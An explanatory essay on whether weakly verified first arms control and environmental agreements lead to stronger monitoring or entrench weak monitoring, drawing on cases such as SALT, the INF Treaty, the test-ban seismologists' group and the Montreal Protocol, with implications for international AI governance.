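# Do weakly verified first agreements lead to stronger monitoring or make weak monitoring permanent?

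## What a weakly verified first agreement is, and what the dispute is about

When states agree to limit a weapon or a dangerous technology, each wants to know whether the others are complying, but often it cannot find out. A weakly verified agreement is one whose monitoring would probably miss a serious violation, because it relies on trust, consultation or self-reporting, or because it covers only part of what the agreement limits. States have signed many such agreements, sometimes hoping to add better monitoring later. People in arms control and environmental policy have long disagreed about whether that hope is reasonable. The dispute now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China have held talks on AI, and states still have few ways to check what others are doing with it.

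### Verification and monitoring

Verification is the process of judging whether a party is keeping an agreement, from collecting information to deciding what it shows. Monitoring is the part that collects the information. For example, recording a tremor with a seismic sensor is monitoring, while working out whether the tremor was an earthquake or a banned nuclear test is a later part of verification. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says verification is meant to detect violations, deter them by making potential violators unsure they would escape notice, and let compliant states show that they are complying.

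No monitoring system catches every violation, so the handbook's working test is whether monitoring has a reasonable chance of revealing a militarily significant one early enough for the other parties to respond. By that test, the strength of monitoring depends partly on what the agreement limits. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. A total ban is also easier to check than a ceiling, because a single missile proves a violation and inspectors don't have to count them all. According to UNIDIR, this encouraged the United States and the Soviet Union to ban intermediate-range missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

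An agreement can have real inspectors and still be weakly verified, because a state can easily show them a factory it has declared but can hardly prove that it has no others. Monitoring may therefore work well at declared sites and badly everywhere else, as nuclear safeguards (the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on civil nuclear material) did before the 1990s.

### From no oversight to inspection

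*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 into four levels: no oversight, consultation, self-reporting, and verification by a body with rights of access. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. The table adds national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching other states from outside their territory, such as satellites and seismic sensors.

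| Level | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | The text provides no way of checking | Geneva Protocol (1925), which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons |
| Consultation | Parties raise doubts with one another | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
| Self-reporting | Each state reports on itself and nobody checks the reports | Arms Trade Treaty, with annual reports on arms exports and imports |
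| National technical means | Each state watches the others from a distance | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| On-site inspection | Foreign or international inspectors visit places where limited or banned activity might occur | INF Treaty (1987) |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide to strength. The Partial Test Ban Treaty has no verification system of its own, but it is not weakly verified in the sense used here. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no clear violation of any nuclear test ban, and distant sensors can detect the sound waves, ground tremors and airborne particles that a test produces.

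According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify*, the strength of an inspection system depends on how many inspection mechanisms it has, how deep the access goes, whether the parties or an independent body do the inspecting, and whether visits happen automatically or only on request. Under the INF Treaty, each side declared its missiles and sites, and inspectors then compared their own counts at those sites with the declaration. For later short-notice visits, a team named its destination only after reaching the other country's point of entry, and the host had nine hours to take it there. Inspections are much harder to start under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which requires 30 votes in a council of 51 states to approve one and has never entered into force.

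### Why states sign before they can verify

Sometimes the tools to verify an agreement do not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on the computations inside data centres, where developers train and run large AI models, would be unverifiable if states adopted them at once. They estimated that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and a more robust system would take one to three years of intense work. A government that wants an agreement sooner has to accept one it cannot yet check.

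In other cases the tools exist but states refuse them. Information that proves compliance can also expose a state's weaknesses, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, an inspector who comes to a missile base to count one type of missile may see other weapons too. Checking a ban on biological weapons could likewise reveal the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. Engineering can ease the conflict, as it did under the INF Treaty, which let inspectors x-ray missile canisters but only at a resolution that hid sensitive design details. How much such devices can help matters for the later argument, because secrecy does not stop being an obstacle just because time passes.

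Time pressure also leads governments to sign. Wan and colleagues argue that strong verification needs mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability, an unusual combination that lasted from the late Cold War until post-Soviet optimism collapsed. A government that expects such a moment to pass may sign a weak agreement now rather than risk getting none. UNIDIR describes similar pressure within negotiations, where negotiators who run out of time in the "end game" leave the details of verification until after signature. This makes agreement easier but may put the treaty's implementation at risk.

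Not every weak agreement is a first step. States on good terms may see little need for checking. Harack and colleagues attribute the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification partly to the great powers' belief that covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. If the parties to an agreement never wanted stronger monitoring, its absence is poor evidence about agreements whose parties did want it.

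### Strengthening, stasis and decay

Once an agreement exists, its monitoring can strengthen, remain in stasis or decay. It strengthens if the chance of catching a serious violation rises, whether through new sensors, wider declarations or better access. It is in stasis if that chance stays roughly where it began, and it decays if the chance falls.

An agreement can decay abruptly, or gradually with no change to its text. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had on-site inspections, and a five-year extension took effect in February 2021. Russia then announced that it would no longer take part in the treaty's verification and consultation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. The Arms Trade Treaty is an example of gradual decay. In *Towards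 an Evidence-Based Arms Control and Disarmament*, a discussion hosted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a speaker reported that 24 per cent of the treaty's parties had still not filed their initial report six years after it entered into force. Only 47 per cent of the annual reports submitted came on time, and states were keeping a growing number confidential.

It can be hard to score whether monitoring in a given case got stronger or weaker. An unchanged system can become less effective as the technology it monitors advances, and UNIDIR warns that verification stays effective only if monitoring tools advance too. Fewer inspections also don't always mean that monitoring has decayed. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in May 2001 because the treaty had always limited them to thirteen years, and both sides had destroyed the missiles long before then.

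States can strengthen monitoring by three routes, and the record looks quite different depending on which of them count.

- **Amending the same treaty.** The parties to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which has kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America since 1967, amended it in 1992. The change left special inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where previously the treaty's own small agency could also carry them out. It shows that the route is open, although replacing one inspector with another is at best a modest strengthening.
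- **Adding a protocol.** The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground American and Soviet nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and relied on national technical means. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to explosions for peaceful purposes and provided for some on-site inspection. New protocols to both treaties later allowed each side to place seismic equipment in the other's country and to inspect tests with planned yields above 35 kilotons. Neither treaty had been in force before the two sides settled these protocols in 1990, so the stronger monitoring did not grow out of years of working under the weak version.
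- **Concluding a successor treaty.** The first Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT I, 1972) relied solely on national technical means. The INF Treaty brought inspections in 1987 and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) extended them to long-range missiles in 1991.

A ratchet is a pattern in which monitoring grows in steps, each of which makes the next easier and is hard to reverse. If only changes to the same treaty count, SALT I did not ratchet, since it never gained an inspector. If successor treaties count, it was the first step in the best-known ratchet in arms control. Including successors seems fairer to how states work, because they often replace a treaty where a legislature would revise a law. But it requires rules for deciding which later treaty continues which earlier one, since the INF Treaty, for example, covered different missiles from SALT I. If the Chemical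 Weapons Convention of 1993 is the successor of the Geneva Protocol, that ratchet took 68 years. The count must also include successors with weaker verification, such as the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, a three-page agreement between the United States and Russia that had no verification provisions, although START I remained in force beside it.

Some changes fit none of these routes. The Geneva Protocol still has no verification mechanism of its own, but from 1980 the United Nations General Assembly passed resolutions that created one outside the treaty, with lists of experts and laboratories that the Secretary-General could call on to investigate alleged use.

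### The causal question

The main question is whether signing a weak agreement makes strong monitoring more likely later than waiting would. Even a perfect count of treaties that gained stronger monitoring couldn't answer it, because the count doesn't show what would have happened if the parties had held out. Suppose, for illustration, that strong monitoring followed four in ten weak first agreements. Signing early would still have lowered the odds if holding out would have led to strong monitoring in six in ten of the same negotiations, but would have raised them if the figure were two in ten.

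Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, give the classic warning that a good record of compliance may show only that the treaties asked for little, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can keep. They imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent, hears few mistakes at concerts either in her own district or in one that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. Her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues therefore measure an agreement's depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes states behave differently from how they would have behaved without it.

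They wrote about compliance and enforcement, but their reasoning also applies to monitoring. Two rivals whose relations are improving may sign a weak agreement early in the thaw and accept inspectors later. The thaw could explain both, and the first agreement might have contributed nothing. Baker's observation that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems succeeded weaker ones is therefore compatible with a ratchet but doesn't establish one. The same caution applies to failures. Lock-in means that weak monitoring persists because the agreement itself makes it harder to replace, so a treaty whose monitoring stayed weak for fifty years is not an example if waiting instead of signing would also have produced nothing.

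Parties that wait instead of signing may still do a good deal of work in the meantime. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes a group of experts, mostly seismologists, who worked from 1976 to 1996 on the design of a worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests, when there was little political appetite for a comprehensive ban. States also held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades until they had solved its verification problem. A weakly verified first agreement should therefore be compared with a refusal to sign that lets talks and technical work continue, and the comparison must include the possibility that the political chance passes and no agreement ever comes. Neither example is a pure case of waiting, because the seismologists began thirteen years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the chemical weapons negotiators already had the Geneva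 Protocol. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from the scarcity of clean comparisons.

Supporters of early agreements expect a ratchet, in which even an incomplete system creates institutions, precedents and expertise that make the next step easier. Sceptics expect lock-in, in which the first arrangement relieves the pressure for a better one. They can cite *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998), which questions whether regimes reliably deepen with age. Other critics object to the weak period itself, because it allows sheltered cheating, in which one party violates the agreement behind monitoring too weak to expose it while the others hold back. The violator can also claim what UNIDIR calls a "clean bill of health". This objection can hold whichever of the other two views is right, because even a working ratchet might take twenty years to produce inspectors,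 and a party could cheat in the meantime.

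## The case that weak first agreements lead to stronger monitoring

Supporters of early agreements argue that joining an agreement changes states, so that monitoring they would refuse today becomes acceptable to them some years later. They don't usually claim that weak monitoring is good enough. The argument comes mostly from international lawyers and political scientists who studied environmental and arms control treaties. Many of them were writing about cooperation in general, so their reasoning needs some adapting to apply to monitoring.

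### Why a loose agreement might be a reasonable start

The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep the agreements they make. They concede that nobody can prove this statistically, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the Turkish border against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think states seldom break treaties deliberately, and they adopt the assumption because it directs attention to what they see as more common problems: the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or skill to do what it promised, or the required changes take years. If they are right, a new agreement needs clarification and technical help more than policing, and weak monitoring at the start does less damage than a skeptic would expect.

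Chayes and Chayes apply similar reasoning to negotiations. Governments that doubt whether others will comply may refuse strict rules and settle for a vaguer agreement. Although critics dismiss such agreements as the lowest common denominator, Chayes and Chayes argue that one may be "the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". Their main example is the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 asked its parties only to cooperate on research, information and policy. Two years later, as scientists came to agree on the danger, the Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut by 2000 in the consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that were destroying ozone. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

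The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal later described this path from soft to hard law in general terms. They define soft law as a commitment that is non-binding, imprecise or without an outside body to interpret it. States accept it more readily when they are unsure how much an obligation will burden them, and they can harden it once they know.

The growth of obligations in the ozone case does not show that monitoring grew. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution is a closer fit. Its parties began with a general agreement to cooperate. In 1984, before agreeing to any emission limits, they signed a protocol on long-term funding for a programme that monitors how air pollutants travel across Europe. They then signed limits on sulphur in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988.

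### Six ways monitoring could strengthen

The literature suggests at least six ways a weak agreement could lead to better monitoring. Better relations between rivals could also improve monitoring, so the most useful evidence for these six is evidence that better relations alone would not explain.

| Mechanism | What one should observe if it is at work |
|---|---|
| A standing body with a budget | Its staff or delegates propose new monitoring, and the parties adopt it without negotiating a new treaty |
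| Routine reporting | Missing or inconsistent reports lead to help or new checks, and reporting then improves |
| Norms | A party that refuses access pays a higher political price than an outsider that does the same |
| A technical constituency (scientists, inspectors and officials whose work is monitoring) | Experts test tools before negotiators need them, and the same people later run the system |
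| Domestic groups with a stake | Ministries, firms or campaigners with no earlier interest in the subject lobby for stronger checks |
| Learning about access | States that have hosted inspectors accept more intrusive visits than similar states that have not |

A standing body matters because treaties are hard to amend. Any dissatisfied party can block or avoid an amendment, so treaty lawyers often let a permanent body interpret the text or change technical annexes by vote. Chayes and Chayes note that the International Monetary Fund used its power of interpretation in 1952 to settle whether it could attach economic conditions to its lending. In arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission under their 1972 agreements, SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. The commission could discuss compliance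 and ways to make the ABM Treaty more viable. Parties can also find a gap in one agreement and close it in the next. SALT I banned deliberate concealment from satellites, yet the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while modifying them. The SALT II treaty of 1979 then prohibited shelters that impede monitoring, although it never entered into force.

One objection is that a commission can do only what its members want. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) supports this, finding that success in resolving disputes under the ABM, INF and START treaties often depended on politics, mainly on how committed the parties were to arms control. Supporters of the position can accept most of this. Antonia Chayes (2006) herself says verification relies on cooperation as well as technology and intelligence. Supporters can also cite UNIDIR's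 finding that technical solutions from such commissions have made it politically easier to settle more serious disputes. But UNIDIR adds that this works best when both sides want to avoid a quarrel, so a commission probably helps willing parties much more than hostile ones.

Routine reporting is supposed to strengthen monitoring by exposing gaps. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the members had fully met the requirement to report their annual CFC consumption. The parties set up a group of experts, which found that most of the missing reports were from developing countries that lacked the technical knowledge to collect the data. The group recommended remedies, and according to Chayes and Chayes the efforts that followed had some success. Downs objects that governments partly choose their own incapacity, and that if others respond to a failure by sending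 money, fixing it may seem less urgent. One reply is that states try hard to report accurately when a treaty cannot function without accurate reports, and neglect reporting when it matters little to the agreement. That would explain the progress under the Montreal Protocol, but it gives little reason to expect similar progress under a treaty whose reports nobody uses.

De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013), in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, build a wider theory on such cases. They describe regimes in which the parties agree on broad goals, monitor and review one another's efforts, and keep revising the rules as they learn. Their three examples are the Montreal Protocol and the regimes on dolphins killed in tuna fishing and the rights of people with disabilities. But they expect such regimes mainly where civil society is active and the issue involves neither fundamental disagreement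 nor high politics. That would exclude much of arms control, and probably an AI agreement between the United States and China.

Norms make the consequences of misbehaviour worse by changing how others interpret it. Chayes and Chayes argue that without the ABM Treaty, a Soviet missile defence would have prompted a limited American response, perhaps a similar system. Building the same defence in breach of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and endangered cooperation for years. A sceptic can answer that this protects only what the treaty contains, so a state that turns inspectors away does not breach a treaty that provides for no inspections.

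Supporters of this view reply that even a treaty without inspectors gives the parties grounds to demand an explanation, and they can point to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States pressed the matter for years and tied it to progress on future agreements, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty's rule seems to have mattered here, but satellites can see a radar of that size, so the episode is weak evidence about violations that only an inspector could find.

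The fourth proposed mechanism is that an agreement gives experts jobs, data and a reason to meet, after which they press for better monitoring tools. This argument draws on the idea of an "epistemic community", a term the political scientist Peter Haas popularised for a network of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and of what to do about it. Emanuel Adler used the idea to explain how American strategists developed the theory of nuclear arms control and how it spread to the Soviet Union. Downs's counterexample is the reconnaissance satellite, which did a great deal for arms control by making states more transparent and reducing the need for on-site inspection. He classes it with technological change, which he thinks influences states more than discussion does. The best reply from those who defend the mechanism is that rivals still have to agree on which data to trust, and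 that this takes years of joint work. Their strongest case is the seismologists discussed below.

Domestic groups can gain a stake in a treaty in several ways. Officials who negotiate a treaty often have to run it afterwards. For most of the first decade of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, many of the people at its meetings had helped draft it, and a violation would have embarrassed them personally. Treaties can also lead governments to create new offices. When the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, the Pentagon set up a special legal unit to review each proposed test against the ABM Treaty. The unit may well have improved American compliance, but its rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had approved them, so it didn't help the Soviet Union check that compliance.

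Firms are a harder case for this position. The American chemical companies DuPont and Allied Signal had strong reasons to lobby for the ozone regime, but Downs attributes this to the CFC substitutes they had quickly developed as evidence of the danger mounted. On his account, new technology led the firms to support the regime, and they then persuaded the government. Supporters of the position could answer that international meetings on ozone had been going on since 1977, so companies had time to anticipate regulation and prepare for it. The sequence of events is consistent with both explanations.

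The last mechanism, learning, matters most for inspections. Chayes and Chayes describe treaty-making as a process in which governments revise their idea of their own interests. A government that hosts a few inspectors might likewise learn that they see less, and do less harm, than its security services had feared. But one of Chayes and Chayes's footnotes counts against this view. When the Soviet Union accepted nearly unlimited on-site inspection in 1987, the United States drew back from its earlier insistence on it, and did the same in the chemical weapons talks. Apparently the United States saw the drawbacks more clearly once real access was likely. Supporters of the learning view can reply that both countries accepted START I's inspections only after hosting those of the INF Treaty. Learning could explain that sequence, but so could the thaw in relations between the two countries. The growth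 of nuclear safeguards offers a longer record.

### The four design rules

Downs places Chayes and Chayes in what he calls the managerial school, which holds that treaties need good management more than punishment. He calls a related group "transformationalist". It makes the bolder claim that taking part in a regime, meaning the rules and institutions that grow up around a problem, changes what states want. On this view, governments that deliberate together and share information come to prefer more cooperation than they did when they joined. Downs draws much of his account from Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, international lawyers who wrote about how countries can share rivers and lakes. They favour a gradual start that builds confidence, and prefer the word "implementation" to "compliance", which they think turns problems into disputes.

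Downs attributes four design rules to this school. Membership should be universal or nearly so, because if participation changes a state's preferences, reluctant states most need to be members. The first commitments should be soft, with few targets or timetables, so that joining requires little of a state. Decisions should need near-unanimity, which assures a cautious government that others won't tighten the agreement without its consent. Finally, the parties should handle failures by negotiation, not coercion, so that a state has less reason to be guarded in discussion, knowing that nobody will force the result on it if it loses a vote.

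None of these rules calls for weak monitoring. The school relies on monitoring and self-reporting to show which states are falling behind, so that the others can coax them back into compliance, and the managerialists regard greater transparency as one of the main remedies for non-compliance. But the rule on decisions can obstruct stronger monitoring, because if nearly every party must consent to inspectors, the most secretive members can delay the rest. The rule on membership makes it likely that the agreement includes such members.

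Downs has two further objections. Deliberation often leads nowhere, as decades of talks between the two Koreas and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus suggest. Waiting for reluctant states also slows cooperation. France and Germany began European integration without Britain, and he doubts that it would have moved as fast if they had first brought Britain into a weak agreement and tried to change its mind. But he concedes that an arms agreement that leaves out a few recalcitrant powers may achieve almost nothing, and that an inclusive beginning may be the better choice in such cases. Rivals that want an agreement only to restrain each other can hardly start with a small group of willing states.

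### The Group of Scientific Experts

The seismologists who began work in 1976 belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts, the best-documented technical constituency in arms control. Its history begins in July 1958, before any test ban, when experts from East and West met in Geneva to study whether a ban could be verified. They agreed that instruments could readily detect tests in the air and at sea, but that a deep underground test could be detected only by its seismic waves. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. These would have identified 90 per cent of the earthquakes equivalent to explosions of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

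Nobody built that network, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground testing legal. Ringdal (1987) showed that the treaty's signatories moved their tests underground, so the number of tests did not fall significantly. The remaining technical obstacle to a complete ban was therefore mainly seismological.

Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva until 1973. After the last meeting, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. This account comes from *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by one of the group's Italian members. In 1976 Sweden proposed such a group to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. The forum created it on 22 July, and it first met eleven days later.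 Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, India and some two dozen other countries took part in its early sessions.

By 1978 the group had designed a network of more than 50 stations around the world, a system for exchanging their data, and international centres to process it. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude, and send the full recording only when somebody asked about a particular event. At first analysts read these measurements off the traces by eye and sent them by telex over the network that weather services used. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that this design is the basis of the monitoring system in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

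The group then tested the design in three large trials, mostly on natural earthquakes. In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent data to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The second trial, in 1991, added a centre in Canberra and exchanged full recordings over fast links. The third began in 1995 with 60 countries and a single data centre near Washington, to which 43 stations sent data continuously and another 90 sent it on request. This trial was still running when states signed the treaty, and the organisation in Vienna that was preparing for the treaty took over its software.

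It also took on many of the group's people. Ola Dahlman chaired the group from 1983 and later the new organisation's working group on verification, according to a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* profile. Svein Mykkeltveit, a Norwegian delegate from 1986, held posts in the same working group from 1997 to 2019, according to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute.

Both signs of a technical constituency are present here. A thaw in American-Soviet relations cannot explain the group's early work, because its members unanimously adopted their *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* (1984) while the two countries' nuclear arms talks were broken off. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a brief from a London research organisation, calls the group the only ongoing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War. It attributes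 the group's longevity partly to a research agenda unconnected to political negotiations.

This may not support signing weak agreements, because the group came from a negotiating forum and not from a treaty. Dahlman writes that governments saw its work neither as a substitute for negotiations nor as a commitment to begin them. An opponent of early agreements could therefore cite the group as evidence for building the expertise first and signing later. Supporters might answer that the group started after the partial ban, but the 1958 experts had identified the problem it worked on five years before that treaty.

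Dahlman thinks the group succeeded partly because it had a formal link to a political body, which made it easier for governments to commit experts and pay for stations. He also credits its long mandate and its freedom to choose its own leaders, of whom it had only two in twenty years. A weak agreement with a standing technical body could provide all these conditions, and might be the only way to get them where no suitable forum exists. The case is therefore good evidence that a technical constituency can strengthen monitoring, but it also shows that such a constituency can be created without a treaty.

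The group's work did not remove the political obstacles either. By the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, yet a treaty banning all tests took until 1996. Three years later the US Senate rejected the treaty. Woo and Hoell write in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force* that verification was still a key concern despite the twenty years of preparation. Corden adds that another issue was whether American warheads would stay reliable without testing, which seismometers could not determine. By 2013 the treaty's monitoring system had sensors at 280 of its 321 planned sites. The sensors can operate before the treaty enters into force, but on-site inspections cannot begin until it does.

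## The case that weak monitoring becomes permanent

Critics of early agreements claim that a weak agreement creates obstacles to stronger monitoring, so states that sign one are less likely to end up with inspectors than states that hold out. They do not deny that monitoring sometimes improves after a weak start. The political scientist George Downs and his co-authors gave the fullest version of this view, though some of the steps connecting their work to monitoring are inferences.

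### What a good compliance record shows

In 1996 Downs and colleagues used a model of two countries that tax each other's imports to explain why most states keep most treaties. Without a treaty, each country charges a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper cuts need the threat of heavier retaliation. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

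States that are unwilling to threaten serious punishment for cheating will choose shallow treaties, and will mostly comply because cheating would gain them little. Weak monitoring is good enough for a treaty that forbids nothing its members badly want to do, and their compliance record will look fine. Members may then cite that record as a reason not to pay for inspectors. If they later tighten the limits, they will be more tempted to cheat, but they may still rely on the monitoring they designed for the shallow treaty.

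Downs and colleagues argue that the early nuclear agreements were shallow in this way. SALT I froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. It also let both sides add submarine missiles. SALT II would have allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and what the two sides already planned to build.

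The INF Treaty and START I are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. START I cut the warheads it counted by about 40 per cent, and neither treaty had formal penalties. They admit that there is "no easy answer", but doubt that the treaties were as deep as they look, because the cuts are measured against the plans of a Soviet political system that was disappearing. They may be right, but this reasoning also makes their theory difficult to refute, since a defender can explain away any deep agreement without enforcement by saying that the parties' interests had changed.

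Critics of early agreements also dispute the use of the ozone regime as a model. Most of the first cuts in CFCs came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that the protocol codified reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. This objection is stronger against the 1987 targets than against the complete phase-out that the parties agreed to in 1990.

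### How amendment rules protect weak monitoring

One reason a shallow agreement might not deepen is path dependence, which means that early choices make it harder to switch to something else later. The political scientist Paul Pierson explains how this affects political institutions in general in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Institutions are expensive to set up, people become skilled at using the ones they have, and others make plans on the assumption that they will last. Pierson thinks politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are, partly because the people who design political institutions often deliberately make them hard to change.

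Treaty amendment rules can make weak monitoring permanent. If every party must approve an amendment, the veto that reassures a cautious government when it joins also lets it refuse inspectors for as long as it likes. Approval becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each party would accept stronger monitoring with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* parties accept is then 0.9 to the power *n*, which is about 35% for 10 parties and 0.5% for 50.

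| Parties that must all consent | Chance that they do |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 44 | 0.01 |

The last row is realistic, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Requiring only fifteen votes out of twenty would raise an amendment's chance of passing from about 0.12 to 0.99. However, an amendment passed by a majority often binds only the states that accept it, so the states that most need inspecting may remain exempt.

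Governments do not decide independently. If a thaw in relations persuades them all at about the same time, the chance that all twenty accept could be much closer to 0.9 than to 0.12. Repeated attempts might also help. If the twenty parties made a fresh and independent decision every five years, they would have a 48 per cent chance of agreeing at least once in five attempts. But a government that refuses once will often refuse again. Unanimity can never be more likely than the consent of the least willing member, so if one government has only a 10 per cent chance of accepting, the chance of unanimity is at most 10 per cent, however willing the other nineteen are. One important state can block an agreement, as the United States did in 2001 when it rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

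### Members who joined because monitoring was weak

The figure of 0.9 may be too high for a weakly verified agreement. A government with a secret programme, or with military secrets near the places inspectors would visit, can join such an agreement at little risk and then vote on whether to strengthen it. If weak monitoring attracts these governments, the agreement's members will be more opposed to inspections than a random group of states.

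Downs argues that weaknesses in treaties are often deliberate, which is a related reason for pessimism. Negotiators may leave a text vague because they could not settle a dispute, and they will probably face the same dispute when they try to clarify it. Leaders may also want to keep the option of breaking a rule. He thinks the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had such mild penalties for so long because governments wanted to discourage routine violations but still be able to protect an industry in a bad recession. If governments left a gap in monitoring for similar reasons, more time and better sensors will not close it.

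The best statistical evidence gives this mechanism little support. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, compared how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They allowed for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open. Treaties with numerical targets had about 30 per cent fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties without them. Clauses on monitoring or enforcement made no significant difference.

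If monitoring does not deter states from joining a treaty, few join because monitoring is absent. The finding also weakens the case for early agreements, because it implies that negotiators gain few members by leaving monitoring out. Both conclusions are uncertain. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a clause existed, and they could not rule out that most of the monitoring and enforcement clauses were nominal. Their sample also excludes failed negotiations. And a government that tolerates reports on its emissions might still refuse to let foreigners into a weapons laboratory.

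### Relief, routine and excuses

An agreement can also reduce the demand for a better one, because people who believe their governments have dealt with a problem tend to turn to others. The usual example is nuclear testing. In the late 1950s, radioactive fallout in milk gave ordinary people a personal reason to oppose tests. Most of the fallout stopped after the Partial Test Ban Treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground, and American antinuclear activism then collapsed. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer attributed the collapse to several causes, including the illusion of diminished risk and the Vietnam War.

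States could monitor the 1963 treaty fairly well, so the relief in this case came from a partial ban, not a weakly verified one. In the ozone case, by contrast, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after states signed the Vienna Convention, and pressure for real limits grew. Relief is probably a bigger problem when the remaining danger is out of sight, as it usually is with a secret weapons programme.

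Pierson's reasoning also suggests that an agency becomes attached to the first design. After ten years of training people to audit declarations, it has staff, software and a budget for that work. Its officials may press for better audits and still see little need for surprise visits to undeclared places. This would limit what a technical constituency can achieve, since the experts who improve an existing method may not be the ones to replace it. There is little direct evidence on this, but Downs and colleagues describe two environmental cases that are consistent with it.

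Oil pollution is the clearer case. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than twenty years discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to a rule that tankers must have separate tanks for ballast water. Checking for a tank in port is much easier than catching a ship discharging oil in mid-ocean. Ports could also detain a ship that broke the rule, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance then became almost perfect. Fishing followed a similar course. Countries widely ignored the rules issued by eleven international commissions, and enforcement became much easier once coastal states controlled the waters within 200 nautical miles of their shores.

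Both weak arrangements lasted for decades, as a sceptic would expect, but neither was permanent. Governments replaced the original design with one that was easier to enforce, rather than gradually improving the old monitoring. These cases alone cannot show whether the early rules delayed the switch.

A reluctant government can also use the existing agreement as an excuse to refuse inspectors. It can say that a treaty already covers the subject and that everyone should concentrate on implementing it. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding rules do not always build on each other, and that states sometimes deliberately use one to undermine the other. They expect this mainly when powerful states disagree about who should gain.

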